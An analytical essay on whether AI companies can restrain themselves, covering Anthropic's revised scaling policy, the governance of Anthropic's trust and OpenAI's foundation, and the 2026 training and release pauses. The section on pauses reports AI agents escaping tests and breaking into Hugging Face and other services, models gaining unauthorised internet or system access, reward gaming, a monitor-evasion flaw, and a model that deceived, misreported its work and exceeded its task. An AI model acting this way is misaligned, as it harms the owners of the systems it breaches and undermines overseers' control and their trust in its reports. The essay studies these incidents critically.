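Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would work as a warning, at least in the political climate of early 2026. He expects that the company would look deluded and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He thinks a company is more persuasive when it calls for a general slowdown from a strong position, much as a chess player's offer of a draw means more when she is winning.

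A promise to stop once a company believes its models are dangerous could also force it to stop too early to have any influence, because it may believe this long before it has evidence that would convince anyone else. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but he doesn't think anyone can define them well enough in advance. He also wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if the whole industry could pause instead.

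Karnofsky defended the new policy but conceded the critics' main point. He wrote that the change would send regulators a substantially true message, including that "we can't leave this up to the companies". If pausing alone would do more harm than good, even a company that wants to stop will keep going as long as its rivals do.

### Why rivals make a poor yardstick

Williams and colleagues published their criticism four months before Anthropic's new policy, but most of it applies to any company that justifies its decisions by pointing to a rival's.

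Such a company first has to know how dangerous the rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. Companies find it hard to tell whether their own models have crossed a threshold, and they know less about other companies' models. A rival may exaggerate its model's abilities in public and keep some of its safeguards secret. Two companies may also protect their models equally well by different methods, which makes comparison harder. Williams and colleagues add that bias may lead companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'.

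These errors can reinforce each other. Suppose two companies each block 90% of attempts to misuse their models, but each believes the other blocks only 80%. Both follow a rule that lets them weaken their safeguards as long as they remain safer than their rival, so both drop to 85%. If each again underestimates the other by ten points, it now believes its rival blocks 75%, and both drop to 80%. If each also regards every small step as a negligible addition to the overall risk, the rule lets them continue.

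Even with perfect information, matching a careless rival usually adds risk. The total accidental harm, such as harm from bad medical advice, depends on how many people use each model. Suppose a careless company's model seriously harms ten people in every million users and a careful company's harms one. With 100 million users each, they harm 1,100 people in total. If the careful company relaxes to its rival's standard, the total rises to 2,000, even though a model that harmful was already available.

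The excuse is more plausible for deliberate misuse, since a terrorist who can already get help from one model may gain little from a second. But he might not know about the weaker model, or might struggle to switch to it. He might also get further by using both, because they have different strengths. The risk of losing control of an AI system is more likely to add up across models. If two models each carry an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

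Arguing that a rival would have caused the same harm may not protect a company in court either. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have made him ill. Each mine could argue that he would have fallen ill without it, but courts in some places would still hold every mine liable. A company that took a precaution and later dropped it would also struggle to claim that it hadn't foreseen the danger.

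Most of these objections are stronger against lowering safeguards than against refusing to pause. Weakening a filter because a rival has a weak one adds to the danger and does nothing to help safety research. A company that keeps its safeguards but continues to develop new models has a better excuse, because pausing might benefit a worse competitor. Anthropic mostly relies on this argument.

GovAI's later analysis of the new policy was more favourable than the brief might suggest. Two of the brief's five authors wrote it, and they agreed that companies face a real collective action problem. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and later invoke the exception, or drop it openly. The second would have given the company a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred the third, partly because they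 had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

They also wrote that a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should push harder for it than Anthropic had. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for AI legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also described voluntary steps the company had taken towards them.

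### When a lone pause would help

The two sides disagree mainly about facts. As the example of the two companies shows, the defence holds only if the careful company is much safer than whoever would replace it. If both companies' models carried the same risk, a pause could not increase the total risk, however many users switched.

A company that wants to keep developing AI makes its own estimate of how much safer it is than its rivals. Every developer can sincerely believe that it is more careful than the others, and if five developers believe this, all five have a reason to continue. The argument for continuing would be more convincing if an outsider had compared their safeguards and found a large difference.

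The defence also works only if the careful company would lose a lot by falling slightly behind. That is plausible for a pause of several years, the kind Karnofsky worried about, but much less plausible for a delay of a few weeks. Few customers would leave that quickly, and the company's researchers could go on studying its existing models. The case against a long pause by one company is therefore a weak justification for refusing a short one.

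The critics are right only if a pause does some good beyond the company that makes it. Rivals might slow down too if they are hurrying mainly because the leader is, and a costly pause might convince governments that the danger is real. Karnofsky expected neither in early 2026, but he was describing the political situation at the time and accepted that it could change. A serious accident or clearer evidence of danger could make the same pause far more persuasive.

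### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

A company can be right to drop a commitment and still deserve blame for having made it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He credits the company for admitting the change in advance instead of quietly ignoring the old policy later, but he thinks it has made future trust and cooperation harder, both between AI companies and with governments.

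The written policy gives Anthropic some defence, because the company had always been able to revise it and the exception for careless competitors was broad after October 2024. But Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, had told a critic that the conditions under which the company committed to pausing were "very clear", and that anyone who thought otherwise hadn't read the policy. He later explained that he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens.

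In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky accepts part of the charge. He writes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. But he says he had seen few specific examples of people who made important decisions because of it.

Critics and defenders partly disagree about what counts as a promise. If it is only what the document literally required, Anthropic changed a policy it had the right to change, but if it also includes what employees led people to believe and what the company did not correct, the charge is largely fair. Habryka himself thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for having published it.

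The dispute also affects whether the new policy can work. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' precautions if they are all careful. Such promises can slow a race only if the companies believe one another, and a competitor that saw Anthropic withdraw one commitment when it became expensive has less reason to rely on the next one.

Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to find a reason to keep going in almost any situation, but he promised to admit he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company announced on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This pause is narrower than the 2023 commitment, which also covered training. Whether it meets Mowshowitz's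 test depends on how long it lasts and how much it costs the company.

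## Whether boards and trusts can hold against profit

Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to structure themselves so that investors could not insist on profit. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board of directors and the board appoints the chief executive, so shareholders who want more profit can replace a board that keeps delaying products. Anthropic and OpenAI gave much of this power to people whom investors do not choose and who can override investors to protect the company's mission.

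Boards and trusts could correct much of what goes wrong elsewhere in the company. A trustee who owns no shares has less reason to hope that a model passes its tests, and she can give full weight to the harm that outsiders would suffer. But she is only useful if she can stop a release and can't be quickly removed for doing so. It also matters whether anyone can make her act, because she may have the power to object and never use it.

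### What the law asks of directors

Both companies are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance investors' returns with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

The duty to balance these aims allows a board to give up profit for safety but hardly ever forces it to. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that courts in Delaware, whose law governs both companies, apply the "business judgment rule" to how directors balance them. Under this rule, a court does not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A stockholder who sued would probably lose, whether the board had delayed a profitable model or released a dangerous one. Some scholars think the legal form adds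 almost nothing, because the same rule protects the directors of ordinary companies when they take the public into account.

Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue over this balance, so the people a model might harm cannot. The $2 million threshold became easier to meet when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, since about 24,000 shares are now enough. A charity worried about AI could buy that many and sue, but the judges would still defer to the board.

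### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which largely separate voting power from financial interest. The company published the arrangement in its October filing, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes most of it.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
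| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

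The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Those four could outvote the others, order the company to hold a model back, and replace a chief executive who refused. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, summarizing the final prospectus, reports that the trust itself does not set strategy, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. If its four directors disagreed with it about a release, the trust would have to replace them and wait for the new ones to act.

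That could take too long, because the trust normally learns of management's decisions about a model's risks only after they are made. So unless the directors object on their own initiative, the trust is usually better placed to respond to a bad release than to prevent one.

The trustees also have to recognise a bad release. Anthropic intends them to be financially disinterested and to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Four of the five seats are filled:

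- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs a think tank on national security.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

All four trustees have impressive careers, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. In a close decision like the one on Mythos 5 and biological weapons, the trustees would depend heavily on information from Anthropic's staff unless they used their right to ask for an outside review. The board has a safety and risk committee, but its members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful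 AI?*.

The founders control most of the decisions that the trust does not. Their single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues, so they can choose the remaining three directors. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast this vote. If they cannot form a majority, the vote generally splits in proportion to the Class A holders' votes. Once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, a 450-day wind-down of their control begins. The board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust would keep its right to appoint the majority of directors.

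Outside investors therefore cannot outvote the founders to force a release. But the founders also have a lot of money at stake. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each held about 240 million shares before the sale, worth about $20 billion at $83 a share. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledged 80% may still motivate them, since someone who plans to give a fortune to good causes has a reason to want it to be large.

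### Who can override the trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect one another, and in 2025 they served one-year terms. A founder or investor who disliked their decisions might prefer to abolish the trust. An earlier forum critique, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it on terms that nobody outside the company had seen.

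In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) write that a supermajority of stockholders can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed, a power they call a "kill switch". They wrote before Anthropic published its filing, which gives the founders more than half of the general vote. If a vote to end the trust counts shares in the same way, outside investors cannot reach a supermajority without the founders, who would also need votes from other stockholders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them.

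On that reading, the trust is better protected against Wall Street than against the company's own founders and employees. They know more than the public about the risks, and many care about safety, but they also own shares. The trust would matter most when they wanted to release a model and the trustees did not.

If the trustees of Anthropic's trust did nothing, hardly anyone would have both the right and a reason to sue them. The trust has a purpose but no individual beneficiaries who could complain. According to the company's legal advisers, the trust agreement lets Anthropic sue, as well as groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. *Amoral Drift* points out that stockholders might sue trustees whose caution cost them money, but presumably won't sue trustees who allow an unsafe and profitable strategy.

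### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI's guardians have more direct power. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the public benefit corporation that sells ChatGPT. Fried and Reiter report that the foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can veto major transactions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also block any of the company's "actions relating to safety and security", which presumably include releasing a dangerous model. On those matters, the company's directors must ignore investors' interests.

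Investors in OpenAI cannot remove the Foundation's directors, whom Fried and Reiter describe as self-appointed. On paper, a committee could stop a release the same day it decided to, and its members could stay in office afterwards.

The weak point is that the Foundation has put all but one of its own directors on the company's board. They are supposed to supervise a business they also help to run, and they may come to see a delay as its managers do. A committee of outsiders would find it easier to say no to the managers, though it would know less about the business.

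If a nonprofit like the Foundation fails to pursue its purpose, usually only its directors and the state attorney general can sue. This gives OpenAI at least one possible enforcer who doesn't profit from releases, which Anthropic's trust seems to lack. But an attorney general would have to learn about the failure and decide it was worth a lawsuit. The arrangement may also change. OpenAI's current structure depends on an agreement it made with attorneys general in October 2025. In an article about Fried and Reiter's paper, Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure makes it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price.

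### Why companies give up a public purpose

Amoral drift is the tendency of a company to give up its social purpose under market pressure. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term in 2017, in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. In their account, a company can drift even if its shareholders care about the harm it does.

Hart and Zingales imagine a bidder who offers to buy a "clean" company and make it "dirty", because the dirty version earns more. Suppose a million shareholders each own 100 shares worth $100 apiece, and the bidder offers $110 a share. Each shareholder would make $1,000 by selling but would pay $5,000 to prevent the harm the dirty company would do. A sole owner weighing those two amounts would refuse the offer. But if a shareholder has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding whether the bid succeeds, keeping her shares is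 worth just 50 cents to her in harm prevented. She sells, and so does nearly everyone else, although each of them would have preferred the bid to fail.

A board that knows this has a reason to make the company dirty before a bidder does. Hart and Zingales add that many directors think the law requires them to maximise shareholder value, so drift can happen without a bidder. Their suggested remedies include shares with unequal voting rights, protective clauses in the company's charter, and boards that shareholders cannot easily replace.

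Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted versions of these remedies. Nobody can buy control of Anthropic on the stock market while the founders hold 50.1% of the vote, and nobody can buy the right to appoint OpenAI's directors. Both companies are therefore fairly safe from drift caused by shareholders, but shareholders are not the only danger.

The law professor Roberto Tallarita first applied the idea to AI companies in December 2023, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*. *Amoral Drift* extends it, arguing that the two companies guarded against the wrong people. They weakened shareholders but gave large stakes in future profits to "superstakeholders," the chapter's term for employees and suppliers who hold equity and whose departure could cripple the company.

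Workers may not restrain a company that puts profit first, although reformers usually expect them to. A worker with no shares might support a delay that made a product safer, but one whose savings depend on the share price has the same reason as an investor to oppose it. Workers who oppose a delay can also put more pressure on the company than small investors can, because it carries on when an investor sells her shares to someone else but may have nothing to sell if all the researchers who train its models leave.

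Anthropic has many superstakeholders. At the November offering price, Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion. Six companies, including the chip makers Nvidia and AMD and the cloud providers Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares alongside the public. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

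Suppliers may have less power over Anthropic than their stakes suggest. The company buys from several of them, so no single supplier can easily shut it down. They also rely on its business, since Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing whether or not it releases a particular model. A supplier that cut Anthropic off over a delay of a few months would hurt its own sales and the value of its stake in Anthropic. It might still offer worse terms on Anthropic's next chip purchase, and outsiders would find that pressure hard to see.

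### Five days at OpenAI

The best evidence for the superstakeholder theory comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The nonprofit's directors had complete control of the business. They had no legal duty to make money for anyone, and investors had no right to remove them.

OpenAI's board reversed its firing of Sam Altman within five days. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied it with computing power, pressed for his return, as did other investors. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them held valuable equity, and the firing had put a valuation of more than $80 billion at risk, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. When Altman returned, most of the directors who had fired him left. Their replacements came mostly from senior positions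 in government and the technology industry.

A board can therefore have every formal power and still lose. The staff's threat to leave also gave the board much less reason to hold firm. If they had left, OpenAI would have become a small nonprofit with little influence, and the same people would have built similar models at Microsoft. A careful company that pauses alone has much the same problem with its rivals, but here the rival would have been staffed by OpenAI's own former employees.

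It is less clear that the employees acted to protect their shares. They may have been loyal to Altman, afraid for their jobs, or angry at a board that had said little beyond having lost confidence in him. An employee with no equity might have signed the same threat. Nobody can separate these motives afterwards, and if loyalty mattered most, paying staff in cash instead of equity would not have saved the board.

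The board's motives are also uncertain. Former director Helen Toner said the aim was to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission. Fried and Reiter write that the directors acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". So the crisis was not a simple contest between safety and profit, and the directors had not asked anyone to delay a model because of a dangerous test result. Employees who would resign over the sudden loss of their chief executive might well accept a three-month delay if the board explained it well.

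*Amoral Drift* predicts in its introduction that governance tools "will continue to fail" to prevent drift at companies like these, which is a stronger claim than one crisis can justify. Elsewhere it says more cautiously that drift is likely, that OpenAI may already have drifted substantially, and that it remains to be seen whether Anthropic can keep its purpose. It also acknowledges that scholars have done little work on how private companies lose a social purpose. The superstakeholder theory is plausible and identifies who had power in 2023, but it does not yet have a record of correct predictions.

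### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may do too much, because they neither answer to investors nor gain when the company does well. If they do too much, they may both harm investors and defeat their own purpose. Most critics worry instead that guardians will be too timid, which Fried and Reiter agree can happen.

The main example is the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about 20 years, the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021, the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Counterboycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their investments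 in Unilever. An activist investor became involved, Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, Unilever responded by overriding the directors and giving the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The firing of Sam Altman nearly wiped out the investors, and the people who reportedly cared most about safety, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may well have become less safe. They also think its 2025 restructuring did little to prevent a repeat, because the Foundation's directors remain fully insulated from investors.

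These are only two cases, and both have other explanations. Ben & Jerry's directors lost because Unilever could hand the business to the Israeli company, and OpenAI's lost because the staff could leave. If the directors had been harder to override, they might have succeeded, so the cases partly support the older worry that such directors are too weak. Unilever's fall in value may also have had causes other than the Ben & Jerry's dispute, and nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have been if the board had left Altman alone.

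Fried and Reiter also count investors' losses as a harm, which is reasonable in a study of corporate governance. But a board that holds back a dangerous and profitable model will usually cost investors money, so such a loss does not show that the board went too far.

Their best point is that a guardian who acts suddenly, explains little and has no plan for the reaction can lose the power to act again. OpenAI's directors used their strongest power first, and most of them were gone within days. A demand for more testing or a short delay would have been easier to defend and harder for employees to unite against.

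Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure because of its kill switch, which they expect to deter trustees from going too far and to let investors dismiss them if they do. But the threat of dismissal would also discourage trustees from making a correct but very expensive decision. During the 2023 crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. His answer was good news for investors but is less reassuring for anyone who wants the trust to be able to stop the company.

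### Companies that foundations own

Nonprofit control has a longer and better record outside AI. Foundations own or control many companies in Europe, although few in the United States have done so since the 1970s. Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen studied such companies in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021). According to the summary of the research in *Amoral Drift*, these companies are relatively profitable, and scholars think foundation ownership can help a firm resist short-term pressure or keep to its founder's purpose. Drift is therefore not inevitable, since a company can compete in ordinary markets for a long time without letting investors decide everything.

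It seems to help if a foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers of the business and also feel like its owners. OpenAI's Foundation has little of that distance, because nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees have more distance, but they may not feel like owners. The trust has no claim on profits, the trustees had one-year terms in 2025, and two of the current four joined in the past six months.

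The European record may not carry over to AI companies. A business owned mostly by a foundation does not usually have outside investors with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, or employees whom a competitor would pay millions to hire. Founders who give a company to a foundation have also often built a stable business first. Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to protect a purpose while growing extremely fast, which requires other people's money. The research shows that guardians can last, but it shows little about whether they can hold back a company's most valuable product.

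### How long a board could hold out

Whether a board can hold back a release depends largely on how much the delay costs the employees the company needs. Suppose an Anthropic researcher will receive shares worth $1 million over the next two years if she stays, and a rival offers her $900,000 to leave. If a three-month delay lowers the share price by 5%, her shares are still worth $950,000 and she has no financial reason to go. If a pause of several years halves the price, they are worth $500,000, which is $400,000 less than the rival's offer. Her colleagues face the same choice, and each departure makes the company less valuable to those who remain.

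A determined board could probably hold back a model for weeks or months, but would struggle to do so for years while rivals carried on. Anthropic's listing may make holding back a model harder, because employees can now see every day how a decision affects their wealth. It may also make doing so easier, because employees who have already sold some shares have less to lose.

Many people joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they might accept a large financial loss if they believed a model was dangerous. Some might leave if the company released it. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. But a few departures put less pressure on a company than a threat to quit from nine-tenths of its staff. Employees could force a company to be careful only if a large share of them were willing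 to leave.

Leaders can also tell employees and investors in advance that safety may come before profit. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he also ruled out bending to business or political pressure. Such a promise is easy to make on the day a company raises $81 billion, but it helps a board that later wants to delay a model. Employees and investors who stayed after hearing it have less reason to feel betrayed by the delay.

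Governance can therefore restrain a release in some cases, and critics who claim it never can go too far. The structures at both companies protect directors who choose caution from being outvoted by investors, whereas shareholders in an ordinary company might remove such directors. But this protection works only while employees, suppliers and investors accept the consequences of caution, and it does nothing if the directors prefer to release. A board that misjudges a danger, or that shares its managers' hopes for a model, can approve the release without breaking any rule, and the people endangered have no vote and almost no way to challenge the decision in court.

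## When companies have slowed down

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some of their training and held back models they could have sold. Anyone who claims the public cannot rely on AI companies to slow down when doing so is costly has to explain these cases.

How much a pause counts against that claim depends on what the company gave up, whether it was free to carry on, and why it stopped. A delay usually costs less than a cancellation. A company that keeps a model from customers may still use it for its own research, where the model can also do damage. A company that stops because it expects a danger has shown more foresight than one that stops after its models have broken into somebody's computers.

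The table lists the main cases up to the end of November 2026.

| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What continued or came out meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos (April) | Forecast of cyber risk | General release | About two months, until a safer version was ready | Claude Opus 4.8, in May |
| OpenAI pauses training (summer) | Its agents broke into Hugging Face and other systems | Some training of its latest models, including its largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Smaller training runs |
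| OpenAI delays Astra (August) | Forecast of Critical cyber ability | Parts of development, and release | 7 August to 3 September | GPT-5.6 Sol stayed available |
| Anthropic pauses some training (August) | Its models entered real systems during tests | Higher-risk training and outside cyber tests | Several weeks, longer for some training | New Claude models in September |
| OpenAI pauses training again (September) | A research model got limited internet access | Training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Customers kept Astra |
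| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results in its own safety tests | Release planned for October | No release by November | Customers kept the earlier Astra |
| Anthropic pauses releases (30 November) | Safety and security work needed to catch up | General release of new advanced models | Just begun | Models already on sale |

The companies made all these decisions themselves. In their posts about the August pauses, neither named the people who had ordered them.

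### Pauses after a break-in

OpenAI's summer pause came after its models had already caused harm. In July, its agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before resuming it. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

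OpenAI wrote that the extra security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It now monitors much more of what its models do during research, and it estimates that this ongoing monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. After the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

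OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Freedman and Hadfield point out that nobody had noticed at the time. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then suspended outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, briefly suspended its own, and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August.

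In the middle of that month, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That statement is compatible with Anthropic's pause, which covered only some of its training. But anyone comparing the companies at the time would probably have thought that only OpenAI had stopped anything.

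After its first pause, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August under stricter rules, but paused it again just over three weeks later because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found several ways out, through badly configured services and previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. The company announced the restart three weeks later.

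Outsiders had not confirmed that all the weaknesses were fixed. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found others, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

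All of these pauses are consistent with the argument against self-regulation. Carrying on would have been bad for business, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits and stricter laws. A company whose agents can escape from its tests also can't be sure its own secrets are safe from them. And nobody had to estimate whether the danger was real, because the harm had already happened. Pausing after an accident may prevent the next one, but it is little use if the first accident is a catastrophe.

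Employees may also have pushed OpenAI towards caution. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit supports outside verification of AI companies, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior staff who had worked on safety or ethics had recently left. Freedman was only making an informed guess about what staff intended. If he is right, employees whose departure could cripple a company can push it towards safety as well as profit, at least when the pause lasts only two weeks.

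### Pauses before anything went wrong

Anthropic slowed some of its work in the spring, before the public knew about any of these break-ins. In February, it discarded three days of training on an early version of Mythos because the model had started to game its rewards. In April, it stopped all changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system for checking them. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and put those tasks back only after fixing them.

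Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, which most had done by early summer. Around the time this began, the company said it would not release Mythos to the public because of the cyber risk, Gizmodo reported. In June, it released a version with stronger safeguards.

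Anthropic put off features that customers might have paid for, and no scandal had forced it to, which counts against the argument. But much of the work also served the company's interests. Better security protects its models from theft, and faulty training tasks produce worse models, so a company that cared only about profit might have done a good deal of the same work.

The effort also overlooked tests run by outside organisations, where the break-ins happened. A company can pause in advance only for dangers it has foreseen, and Anthropic admitted in a later analysis that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

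Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, which kept those tasks in use longer. The reviewers may have been overworked, since problems were appearing faster than the company could fix them, or they may have wanted the warnings to be wrong. Anthropic's account leaves the reason unclear.

OpenAI's delay of Astra was also based on a forecast. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI delayed it even though the company's Critical threshold could have been read more narrowly. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The decision is good evidence that commercial interest does not always lower a developer's estimate of risk.

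However, the delay was short, and OpenAI had said from the start that it would eventually release the model. In August, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $40 billion a year. If Astra increased that by a quarter, a four-week delay would cost about $770 million, or roughly 0.05% of the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking a few weeks later. The one-quarter increase is an invented figure, but the true increase would have to be many times larger for the delay to threaten the company.

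Restrictions on customers, such as the limits on Astra's advanced cyber functions, cost a company less than a pause because it can still sell the model's other functions. But they don't control how the model behaves inside the company, so OpenAI needed separate controls for that.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best counterexample is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. The company announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking first. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was "a trade-off" in anything to do with safety.

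OpenAI gave something up when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety failures. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the model had fixed a complaint that its predecessor was sometimes lazy. The announcement came on the eve of OpenAI's annual developer conference, and Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the announcement. The article also reports that OpenAI will train the underlying model further for later versions of GPT-6, so the company kept much of what it had paid for.

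A critic can attribute part of this decision, too, to commercial interest and outside pressure. A model that misreports its own work and exceeds its instructions is dangerous, but it is also a bad product that many businesses would not want. Customers had only just received the previous Astra. OpenAI was also under unusual outside pressure. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

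The case therefore shows that OpenAI's own tests can stop a release when the fault would also annoy its customers. It is weaker evidence that they would stop a model that users like but that endangers other people. If a model helped a million biologists and, very occasionally, a terrorist, its users would rate it highly, and the company would find it much harder to explain to investors why it had not released the model.

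Jain said OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests a lower bar for internal use. That may be reasonable, because a company can watch its own staff more closely than its customers. But a model can still do harm before it reaches customers, since the July break-in involved one that OpenAI had not yet released.

### What would refute the argument

The argument is consistent with pauses that are short, cheap or hard to avoid. If it is right, long and expensive pauses will be rare, and a company will find reasons to end them when its rivals gain ground.

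The strongest evidence that a company will put safety ahead of profit would be a decision to hold back a finished and popular model for, say, a year because of a danger that had not yet harmed anyone. The company would have to do this while competitors sold similar models and took its customers, and when no court or government was about to force it to. One such case would prove that this restraint is possible. It would take several cases, at different companies, to show that the public can rely on it, because a single less careful developer can still release a dangerous model.

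No pause up to November 2026 comes close to that. Most of those with a known end lasted weeks, and the longest, for Mythos, lasted about two months. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, thinks the length matters less than whether a company gives itself enough time to meet a reasonable standard. She saw the August pause as a good sign and a possible guide for handling later concerns. She has a point, since a two-week pause that fixes the problem is better than a year of doing nothing. But OpenAI set the standard itself and decided when it had met it, and it had to stop again within a month.

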